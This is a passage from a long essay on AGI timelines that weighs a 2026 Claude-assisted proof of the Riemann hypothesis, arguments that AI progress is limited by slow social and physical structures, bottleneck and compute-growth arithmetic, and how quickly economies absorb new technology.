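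A reader who trusts Lean still has to know that the code states the right theorem, that it contains no hidden assumptions and that the checking program has no relevant bug. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, tested all three. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiled in full, that its main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker accepted the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which develop the language and its main library, certified both the statement and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November. Two of the checkers these groups used come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved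 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. It passed six checkers the next day, and the result is now about as secure as a computer-checked theorem can be. The shorter version proves the same theorems, so most of the original was probably unnecessary.

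Nobody fully understands the proof, however. Rubinstein is writing a guide in ordinary mathematical language with help from several AI models. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements that it did not prove. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The institute's president said the rules date from before AI.

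Alpöge contributed more than a question. In the note, quoted at length in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right version of the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him, often in areas of mathematics he has not mastered. In a news report reposted as Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Other people's work also mattered, as Alpöge's timeline begins with an argument that OpenAI published on 6 October, about six weeks before he finished.

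This is Alpöge's own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. It does show that an expert and an AI can do together what neither had done alone. A better test of Claude's own ability would be to give the same starting point to someone who knows less number theory and see how far the pair got.

A similar difficulty applies to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, which OpenAI claimed to have solved in September. Infobae reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who were working on the problem, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If the accusation were true, the solution would be much weaker evidence that the model can originate ideas.

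### Whether these are new ideas

In March 2026, Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians valued problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure a solution would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The quasi-Riemann proof seems to contain roughly this kind of connection, so it should get some credit by that standard even though experts found no new concepts in it.

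The full proof may contain more. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, thought at first glance that it used "completely different ingredients" from the earlier one, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. Neuroscientist Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, leans towards existing techniques and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov by searching further ahead than any person could. But Deep Blue chose from a few dozen legal moves in most positions. Someone writing a proof can introduce almost any object at any step, so a search will fail without good judgement about what to try.

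De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof must give people understanding, and that the AI proofs do not. They have a good case about what mathematics is for, but a person can have a new idea and explain it badly. The lack of a readable account is still a practical weakness, because a researcher who cannot explain a discovery is less useful to colleagues.

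By Benson-Tilsen's definition, Claude probably originated something. Alpöge credits it with one step, the length of a chain of transformations that the argument needed, which Claude could not have copied from an earlier proof of the hypothesis. But one step is much less than Benson-Tilsen is looking for. He has said AGI would seem substantially closer to him if a model produced new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. Mathematicians have not yet found such a concept in any of the 2026 proofs, and they have hardly begun to read the largest one.

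Another possible reply is Benson-Tilsen's argument in the dialogue that when language models do something impressive, people should also conclude that the task needed less general intelligence than they had thought. The Riemann hypothesis may be an example. Alessandro Masullo has worked without AI for almost 12 years on a different proof. His former doctoral adviser considers the 940-page draft credible, although Masullo says it is far from ready. If the draft holds up, one determined person could solve the problem with existing tools. The reply becomes unreasonable if Benson-Tilsen makes it after every success, because then no achievement could count against his view.

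The results should still raise a low forecast. Suppose someone starts from Benson-Tilsen's 4% and thinks a proof like this by 2026 was five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2030 as if it does not. Their forecast should rise to about 17%. If mathematicians find a concept in the proof that they go on to use elsewhere, and that raises the ratio to ten, the forecast should rise to 29% instead. Both figures are well below Demski's 50%.

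Mathematics alone is unlikely to supply what current AI lacks. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with everyday tasks such as planning a wedding. A model can use Lean to check a proof within minutes or hours, but a manager who reorganises a department may wait a year to find out whether it helped, and may still be unsure.

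## The argument that AGI must evolve with society, industry and knowledge

A manager who has to wait a year to learn whether a reorganisation worked can't shorten the wait by thinking harder. Several sceptics believe that progress in AI depends on many slow processes of this kind. Put together, their arguments would run as follows:

1. General intelligence depends on social structures (institutions, markets, law), physical ones (chips, power stations, laboratories, robots) and intellectual ones (theories, methods, skills).
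2. People improve these structures by trial and selection, trying variants and keeping what works.
3. Each structure needs the others, so the slowest one sets the pace.
4. The slowest one takes decades to change.
5. Anyone who is confident of AGI within a few years is therefore overconfident.

François Chollet, Kevin Kelly, Robin Hanson and Ege Erdil each defend only part of this argument. They disagree about what is slow, and some of them are not arguing about when AGI will arrive.

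### Four versions

Chollet argued in a 2017 essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, or runaway recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky quotes much of the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet says a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, he says, and a clever child raised in the jungle would not become a scientist. He thinks most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers and mathematics. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, over a very long time, and that no single AI will be able to create a better one alone.

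This comes closest to the full argument, but Chollet doesn't draw its conclusion. In 2025 he expected AGI in about five years. In March 2026, according to the notes for an episode of the podcast Lightcone (2026), he said that general intelligence may need a fundamentally different approach. His claim is about missing ideas, which a small group could come up with without waiting for society to change.

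Kelly, a technology writer, argues in *Thinkism* (2008) that people who expect a sudden technological leap confuse intelligence with work. Thinking alone can't reveal how a cell ages or make nuclear fusion practical. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Kelly still thought that smarter-than-human AI might well appear long before 2045, probably from Google, but he argued that not much would happen the next day.

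Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated Yudkowsky in blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagines a company called UberTool, which owns tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson thinks investors should doubt this plan, and gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who came close to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet these tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concludes that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which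 usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson expects AGI much later than Chollet does. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he puts human-level AI at least a century away, partly because most innovation comes in many small steps and the current boom looks to him like earlier ones. If his median is exactly 100 years and the yearly chance is constant, AGI has about a 2% chance of arriving in any three-year period. This is in line with Davidson's base rates, so the forecast is not extreme. But it gives almost no weight to recent progress, and the comparison with earlier booms is hard to defend now that OpenAI and Anthropic together take in $100 billion a year.

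### Erdil's numbers

Only Erdil's version of the argument has a detailed calculation behind it. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025), he gives a median of about 20 years until AI does all remote work, and about a 30% chance that this happens within ten years. He expects AI to need far more computing power and real-world data than it has, and thinks that only a growing economy can supply them, but he does not say that institutions have to evolve.

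Erdil starts from the roughly $7.4 trillion a year that Americans earn in jobs they could do from home. He multiplies this by four to cover the whole world, then lowers the result because other countries have fewer such jobs, and gets roughly $20 trillion. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, would reach that much yearly revenue in seven or eight years if it kept growing at the same exponential rate. But Erdil expects the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling, which would extend the time needed to decades. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about a tenth as fast after the dotcom boom ended.

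Revenue has not slowed since he wrote. By Todd's figures, the revenue of the leading AI companies was growing at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. The table starts from the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached by July 2026 and shows when they would reach Erdil's $20 trillion. (It is only a rough check, because Erdil used Nvidia's revenue.)

| Growth from July 2026 | Revenue reaches $20 trillion |
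|---|---|
| Eightfold every year | Early 2029 |
| Doubling every year | Early 2034 |
| Eightfold a year at first, but each doubling takes 43% longer than the last | Late 2037 |

The last row applies Erdil's slowdown to the faster starting point and still gives a date more than seven years before his median. The first row is hard to believe, because $20 trillion is nearly a fifth of the world's current output. Every row concerns the point at which employers everywhere are paying for AI, which would come later than AGI in a laboratory.

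The title of Erdil's essay makes him sound more certain than he is. His estimates of a 30% chance in ten years and 50% in 20 both fit a nearly constant rate of 3.5% a year, which implies about a 15% chance by the end of 2029. He has also changed his mind. In an earlier dialogue, *AI Timelines*, he expected a wait of 40 years until AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, compared with Cotra's 13 and Kokotajlo's four. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his separate, later forecast for the economy, which is 30 to 35 years or more until American growth exceeds 5% a year. Fortune reported that he was among the Epoch researchers who left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he has no obvious financial reason to make automation sound distant.

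### Yudkowsky's replies to Chollet and Hanson

Yudkowsky usually asks why Chollet's arguments don't also show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. Humans, like chimpanzees, depend on their bodies, their surroundings and each other, yet they have walked on the Moon. The comparison shows that dependence on an environment sets no useful limit on ability. It is weaker evidence about speed, because humans needed thousands of generations of accumulated culture to get to the Moon, and Chollet could cite that in his favour.

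A better reply is that any learner needs some experience of a new situation, but it doesn't follow that an AI needs decades of it. Perhaps an AI would take three days to learn to control an octopus's body. Chollet's examples show that intelligence needs an environment, but the argument for a long wait also depends on an AI learning slowly from that environment.

Yudkowsky's example of fast learning is the board game Go. Human players acquire their skill from a tradition that no individual could have reinvented. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, started with records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with none and became far better than any human after three days of playing against itself. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play a whole game in moments and determine who won, neither of which is true of running a hospital. Go shows that an AI can sometimes replace a long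 human tradition quickly, when it can generate its own trials.

He also doubts that civilisation's size gives it as large an advantage as Chollet supposes. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated online under four chess masters. People work together inefficiently because speech is slow and each new person has to learn everything again. These limits also weaken Hanson's argument, on the podcast *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion* (2023), that firms are already superintelligences and improve only slowly. A firm can't copy its best engineer the way an AI company can run thousands of copies of its best model.

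Yudkowsky replied to Hanson that Engelbart's tools lacked "recursivity", by which he meant how quickly a competitor can use its own output to make further progress. A better mouse helps a programmer slightly but does none of the programming. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood the term and did not see why AIs would have a bigger cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

The evidence from 2026 supports Yudkowsky's view more than Hanson's. METR guesses that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, while Engelbart's tools gave his team no comparable speedup. Hanson can still point out that AI mainly assisted Anthropic's staff, that the company buys its chips from others, and that its models learned from text written by millions of people.

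Hanson and Yudkowsky were mostly arguing about whether one project could pull far ahead of all the others. Yudkowsky commented that Hanson should have called one of his posts "Local vs. Global Takeoff". Even if Hanson is right that knowledge leaks and that no company will take over the world, a dozen companies could still reach AGI within a few months of each other in 2028.

### Does society have to change first?

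People often combine the belief that AI will be slow to build with the belief that society will be slow to absorb it, but Sarma and colleagues treat the two as separate dimensions. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) says AGI would not immediately spread everywhere or remove limits on infrastructure and supply chains. Those limits would slow AGI's effects without delaying its invention.

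Intelligence does depend on social structures, but this premise is easy to overuse. Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. An accountant's techne depends on tax law, banks and spreadsheets. These already exist, so a newly qualified accountant can use them without waiting for them to evolve, and so can an AI that matches accountants. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also holds that intelligence is inseparable from its surroundings, but uses the idea to ask whether general intelligence is worth having, not when anyone will build it.

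Society would have to change before AGI only if AI had to be widely used to become good enough. This might be true of some professions that LEAP's AGI has to cover, because much of what a good lawyer or negotiator knows is not written down. Companies might have to use AI in thousands of offices to collect that knowledge, which would require clients, regulators and insurers to accept the AI while it was still mediocre. Erdil expects real-world data to run short, which is a version of this concern.

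The argument that AGI must evolve with society fits an older picture of AI development better than it fits current practice. Foresight Institute's *The Software of Civilization* describes intelligence as a collection of skills that people build separately and immediately connect to existing social systems, such as an app or an accounting practice. If AI had developed only in this way, its abilities could not have got far ahead of its use. Instead, companies train general models and find out afterwards what they can do. Claude could, for example, help prove the Riemann hypothesis without mathematics departments first changing how they work.

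### What a laboratory can provide for itself

The evolutionary argument is weakest against forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An AI company already has most of what an automated researcher needs, including code, computers, records of past experiments, colleagues and a way to measure whether a new model is better. The researcher doesn't need a new law or a different labour market, although its experiments may still have to compete for chips.

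AI research also proceeds by trial and selection, but such a process can be fast or slow, depending mainly on how long each trial takes and how many have to happen one after another. Bacteria evolve faster than elephants because their generations last minutes or hours instead of decades. Similarly, a test of a small language model takes hours, a clinical trial takes years, and it may take a decade to find out whether a court reform worked.

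Running more copies of an AI helps only with trials that can happen at the same time. A thousand copies could each work in a different firm for a month and gain 83 years of combined experience, but none would have seen how a two-year project ended. If learning to manage such projects takes three attempts, each using lessons from the one before, it will take six years regardless of the number of copies.

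A company can get around this by hiring experienced managers to judge the AI's decisions, or by training the AI on the emails, plans and accounts of projects that finished long ago. Firms have decades of such records, but nobody knows how much of a manager's skill an AI could learn from them. The answer matters a good deal for LEAP's AGI, because if old records are enough, the AI could learn without waiting years for new projects to finish.

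### Simulations and real experiments

Kelly anticipated the reply that an AI could run its experiments in simulation. He granted that people will one day simulate cells and speed the simulations up, but said that somebody would still have to test them against real cells, and that those tests could go no faster than the cells do.

This is right about new simulations, but researchers can reuse a simulation many times once it has passed its tests. If they spend two years checking a model of some cell process, and the model then replaces 50 experiments that would have taken a year each in sequence, they save 48 years. They lose that saving if each new question involves conditions they haven't tested the model under.

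Kelly and Yudkowsky both mention protein folding. Kelly mocks the hope that an AI would solve it in a few hours, while Yudkowsky considers it a plausible achievement for a superhuman AI. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since learned to predict the shapes of most proteins, and it can do so quickly because it learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades determining by experiment.

For AGI limited to desk work, most of the relevant trials already take place on computers. Whether simulation is enough matters much more for definitions that include physical skill. A robot can practise in a virtual kitchen at many times normal speed, but its makers still have to find out how it behaves in a real kitchen with a wet floor and a toddler.

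### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose that a process would take 40 years at the old pace, that AI speeds up part of it, and that the rest can't go any faster. If f is the fixed share and s is the speed-up of everything else, the whole process takes

40 × (f + (1 − f)/s) years.

If 20% of the work cannot be sped up and the rest goes a hundred times faster, the work takes 8.3 years. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

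| Share that can't speed up | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22 years | 20.2 years | 20 years |
| 20% | 11.2 years | 8.3 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 7.6 years | 4.4 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 5.8 years | 2.4 years | 2 years |
| 1% | 4.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.4 years |

With a hundredfold speed-up, the process can finish within three years only if the fixed share of the work is below about 6.6%. A tenfold speed-up is not enough, because the process would take four years even if none of the work were fixed. When half the work is fixed, raising the speed-up from tenfold to infinite shortens the process only from 22 years to 20.

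In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky gave rough guesses that fit this formula. He thought that AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, but whose computers stayed the same, might make progress 50 times as fast. This implies a fixed share of about 2%, so the 40-year process would take less than ten months. With a share of 20%, the same formula gives eight years. Neither figure comes from a measurement, and people who argue in words like "bottleneck" can easily miss the difference between 2% and 20%.

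The share can also change. Yudkowsky points out that clever people look for ways round bottlenecks, and that the world economy has kept growing exponentially as a result. He rightly uses this growth to refute Chollet's claim that self-improving systems make only linear progress in practice. But an economy that grows by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, so it is a poor example of rapid progress.

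The calculation's most important number is also an assumption, since nobody has shown that AGI would be 40 years away at the old pace. If it were ten years away, a 20% fixed share and a hundredfold speed-up would give about two years, and even a speed-up of two, close to what METR found at Anthropic, would give six. With 40 years of work left, a speed-up of two gives 24. The evolutionary argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the slowest structure takes decades, and supporters need evidence for that premise about AGI specifically, not technology in general.

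### A century in a decade

The same formula applies to forecasts about AI's effect on science. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue from the rapid growth of AI research effort that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress within a decade. But even if thinking became 100 times as fast, this would be possible only if at most 9% of the work still had to run at its old speed.

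Hassabis has gone further, saying in May 2026 that AGI would be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed", according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. If he meant ten times as much change in a tenth of the time, the pace would be a hundred times as fast, which is possible only if less than 1% of the work can't be sped up. Kelly's examples of cells and colliders are strong objections to that figure. They are weaker against MacAskill and Moorhouse, because some fields, such as mathematics and software, have hardly any slow experiments, and the average pace across all fields could rise a great deal even if medicine sped up only threefold.

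Magnus Vinding objects to such forecasts on more general grounds in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Improving technology takes contributions from the whole economy, so he thinks that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can. He accepts that growth has accelerated sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends in economic growth and computer hardware give reasons for doubt. This is a serious objection to forecasts of a century of progress in a decade, but a poor one to forecasts of AGI by 2030, because a company could build AGI while the economy grows at an ordinary rate.

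### Chips, power and money

Physical supply limits development more directly than institutions do. Erdil's proposed threshold for automating all remote work is when AI chips can do as much computation as all human brains. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, eight billion brains do 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹. That capacity would have to grow 2,000-fold, or double about 11 times, to reach the threshold.

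Erdil expected this to take something like 20 years. But 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI analysis that the world's AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months. At that rate, eleven doublings would take about six and a half years, until mid-2031. At one doubling a year, they would take until the end of 2035. If AI had to match only the brains of remote workers, and they were a tenth of the world's population, the date would be about two years earlier at the faster rate and more than three years earlier at the slower one. AGI itself needs much less computing capacity, since a company that could run a few thousand copies of it would already have built it.

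A seven-month doubling time already reflects any shortages of power and memory chips that companies have faced. If worse shortages lengthened it to a year and lasted for two years, capacity would grow fourfold in that time instead of almost elevenfold, leaving it ten months behind schedule. At this rate, capacity would take 24 years to fall a decade behind. Epoch expects the largest data centre to barely grow for about a year, which could delay a single enormous training run by a similar amount.

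Money is the supply most likely to cause a long delay. If investors lost confidence and growth in capacity slowed tenfold, as growth in internet revenue did after 2000, each doubling would take almost six years, and reaching Erdil's threshold would take more than 40. A crash would hurt AGI research less than this suggests, because companies would keep their chips and could go on improving their methods, but it could still easily delay AGI by several years. Someone who is 90% sure of AGI by the end of 2029 must think such a crash is very unlikely, or expect AGI to arrive before it.

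### Pauses and regulation

Chollet predicted that if a system began to improve itself quickly, "antagonistic processes" would appear and stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026, a mild example of such a process, but the pauses did not stop much. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was still visible in data up to October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and had a successor ready by mid-November.

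Pauses of weeks or a few months change a forecast only slightly. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving between the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, at a constant monthly rate. If pauses take up three of the 36 months and no relevant progress happens during them, the chance falls to 47%. If they take up a whole year, it falls to 37%. These figures assume every leading company stops at once. When only one stops, the effect is smaller, because its competitors carry on and its own researchers can still study existing models and plan the next one.

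A delay of several years would require governments to act together, because otherwise development could continue wherever it remained legal. Forecasters disagree about how likely this is, but the possibility is a good reason to keep some probability on late dates. A ban would delay AGI because people had chosen to stop it, which is a different reason from the evolutionary argument's claim that AGI has to wait for better institutions.

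### What the argument does to a forecast

The evolutionary argument can limit how confident a forecaster should be even if they think it is probably wrong. Suppose that the argument, if sound, rules out AGI by the end of 2029. Someone who gives it a 20% chance of being sound can't give AGI more than an 80% chance by then, even if nothing else could go wrong. To forecast 90%, they would have to give the argument at most a 10% chance, even if they had no other doubts.

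A sceptic who relies on this argument needs far more certainty. If AGI would have a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 without these constraints, the sceptic has to be about 97% sure of the argument to lower the forecast to 1%. Nothing in Chollet, Kelly, Hanson or Erdil justifies that much confidence. The claim that the slowest necessary structure takes decades is the least supported of the five steps. Erdil, who has done the most to quantify the constraints, still gives AI about a 15% chance of doing all remote work by the end of 2029.

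The weight this argument deserves also depends on the definition of AGI. Hassabis's definition includes physical skill, so people may have to build and test robots in real homes and workplaces, and a one-in-four chance that this takes until after 2029 seems a modest estimate. LEAP's AGI may have to spend years in the professions before it can learn them, and a 10% chance that this delays it past 2029 is also easy to defend. A 90% forecast for either milestone by the end of 2029 is therefore overconfident on these grounds alone. A 90% forecast for an SAR may also be overconfident, but the reasons would have to be obstacles within AI research itself, such as AI failing to acquire research taste or a shortage of chips for experiments.

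## How long economies take to absorb a new technology

If a laboratory built AGI in 2028, hospitals, insurers and tax offices would still have to work out how to use it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for slow change, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy gradually.

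### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor borrow their framework from studies of how earlier technologies spread. Invention produces a new method, such as a better language model. Innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption happens when a person or firm starts using the product. Diffusion is the wider process in which use spreads and organisations, habits and laws adapt.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a conference talk from July, Narayanan (2026) applies a version of this to software. Models are improving rapidly, coding agents have turned them into products, and programmers have learned to supervise the agents. He calls the last and slowest stage adaptation. In software, it might mean that companies have their own programs written instead of buying ones made for millions of users. He thinks this stage takes decades and has barely begun, even among programmers, who took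 up AI early.

In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe "speed limits" that delay the economic effect of a new capability. Somebody has to build a product, managers have to change how people work, and regulators may have to change rules that forbid its use. Much professional knowledge is also unwritten, so models can't easily learn it. The limits are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. They apply less to misuse, because an attacker can use a new capability without reorganising a company.

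Unreliability is another obstacle to adoption. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. An employer could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the second one did. METR's results for GPT-5 were a mixture of the two patterns. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

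### Electric motors in steam factories

The usual precedent is electrification, which the economic historian Paul David studied in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were wondering why computers had not raised productivity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, according to Buteau's summary of David's work, 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. The motors' share reached half around 1920, about forty years after the first stations opened.

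A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned a long shaft. Belts connected the shaft to the machines, so the machines had to stand along it. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft and belts, which brought little benefit. They gained more by giving each machine its own motor. *Big tech transitions are slow* (Roots of Progress, 2024) explains that this meant redesigning the whole factory and its equipment, after which owners could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them. They also had to hire and train people differently. Few owners wanted to scrap a steam plant that still worked, so much of the change waited for new buildings.

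Total factor productivity in American manufacturing, which is the output not explained by the amount of labour and capital used, then grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the decade before. David found that industries that had installed more of the smaller motors tended to speed up more, and this relationship accounted for about half of the acceleration. The timing fits his explanation well, but a comparison between industries can't prove that the motors were the cause, and the other half of the acceleration came from something else.

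Electrification is also only one precedent. The economist Paul Krugman considers it a good parallel but wants people to give equal weight to two other episodes: the productivity boom after the Second World War, which had no radical new technology behind it, and the boom that computers eventually brought, which ended disappointingly early. The delays may also be getting shorter. The IMF (2025) notes that computers and communications raised productivity more than steam did, and sooner, and infers that societies have become better at using new technologies. Forecasters who expect AI to take forty years because electricity did are ignoring this trend.

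### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson gave a more general explanation of the delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, firms have to invest in things like new processes, business models and retraining. Much of this spending creates an asset that national statistics don't count, so productivity at first looks lower than it is.

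Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. It assigns ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten employees have produced a valuable new process. The next year all 100 use that process and produce 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third from the year before, but the new process is only 20% more productive than the old one. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J.

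When Brynjolfsson and his co-authors counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software, they estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official measure.

The J-curve is hard to test early on because it predicts weak results at first. Spending would also rise while earnings stayed flat if AI were simply less useful than its buyers hoped. But if the J-curve is right, productivity at firms that finished reorganising some time ago should already be rising faster than at similar firms that bought the same software and changed nothing else.

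### Adoption and results in 2026

AI has spread far faster among individuals than electricity did, but much less far into the work of firms. OpenAI reported ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its release. In August 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed the US Census Bureau's survey of firms. Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world* reports that the consultancy McKinsey published *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, the same month. The software figures come from the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), and the revenue figure comes from Todd.

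| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| People using ChatGPT each week | 800 million |
| US firms using AI | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier |
| Companies with over $1 billion in revenue that are scaling AI agents | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Respondents reporting any effect of AI on operating earnings | 37%, unchanged in a year |
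| Programmers' coding activity with AI | Up by as much as 180% |
| Software releases | Up 30%, with no matching rise in downloads |

The Census figures show AI spreading quickly by historical standards. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve at its recent pace, half of American firms will be using AI about three years and four months after the 22% reading. If it rises by a steady half a percentage point a month, reaching half will take four years and eight months. Factory motors took about nine years to go from 22% to half, judging by a smooth curve through David's figures.

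This comparison overstates how far AI has spread, because a firm counts as a user even if one employee occasionally drafts letters with a chatbot, whereas David's figures measure the share of power that motors supplied. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an older figure that is more comparable to David's. About 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. By share of working hours, AI was about as far along as factory motors had been in 1899.

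Revenue growing at an eightfold annual rate is harder to reconcile with slow diffusion, because customers are clearly finding something worth paying for. But revenue measures spending, and the J-curve predicts that spending comes well before results. A hundred billion dollars is also less than 0.1% of what the world produces in a year.

The coding figures show why results can lag even when AI does a task well. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. Narayanan guesses that writing the code was about a third of the work. If AI makes that third 2.8 times as fast (the 180% increase) and leaves the rest alone, output rises by 27%, close to the 30% rise in releases. Even instant, perfect coding would raise output by only 50%. The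 match may be partly luck, because Narayanan and Kapoor cite what appears to be the same study for an eightfold increase in lines of code, and using that figure gives a 41% rise in output.

They also argue that companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. New York State asks firms that announce mass layoffs whether AI was a reason, and by late May only one had said yes. That firm laid off 46 workers, about 0.2% of all those laid off in the period. In a survey of over 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. A drop in hiring would be an earlier sign of AI's effect than layoffs, and the evidence on hiring supports their argument less well. Federal Reserve economists estimated that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than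 it would have without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good evidence about AI that does part of a job. They go further and claim that deciding what to build and delivering it are hard to automate for reasons other than AI's limited abilities. Some of those reasons would remain however much AI improved. For example, a customer may want a person to be legally responsible. But much of deciding what to build is interviewing users, comparing options and planning, which AGI could do by definition.

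### Could AI do the adapting?

Unlike an electric motor, which could not redesign the factory around it, a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own adoption by mapping a firm's procedures, writing the software to connect its systems, and training the staff. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project directly disputes the claim that AI will spread slowly. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens makes the related point that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this wouldn't show they will stay gradual.

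As with research, the time AI could save depends on how much of the work it can't speed up. If AI did half the work of a 20-year adaptation ten times as fast, adaptation would still take 11 years. If it did 90% of the work at that speed, adaptation would take just under four years. The part it couldn't speed up would include waiting for contracts to expire, for legislatures to change laws and for customers to trust the results. Some of the delay would be deliberate, since Narayanan and Kapoor want societies to keep people accountable through law and shared norms, and more capable AI doesn't make voters more willing to give up that accountability.

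New firms could avoid part of the delay. An accountancy practice that starts with AI staff has no old procedures to replace, and established practices would have to match its prices or lose clients. The new practice would still need a licence, insurance and a reputation, so new firms would speed adoption most in lightly regulated work such as software and advertising, and least in heavily regulated work such as medicine.

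Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which they wrote with three *AI 2027* authors. The paper defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works with others at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until roughly the arrival of strong AGI, and that events will not be normal at all if companies develop and deploy it within the next decade. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings because an electric motor was a poor drop-in replacement for a steam engine. Strong AGI would be a much better drop-in replacement for an employee, because it could learn a badly organised firm's procedures as an employee does, without anyone redesigning the firm.

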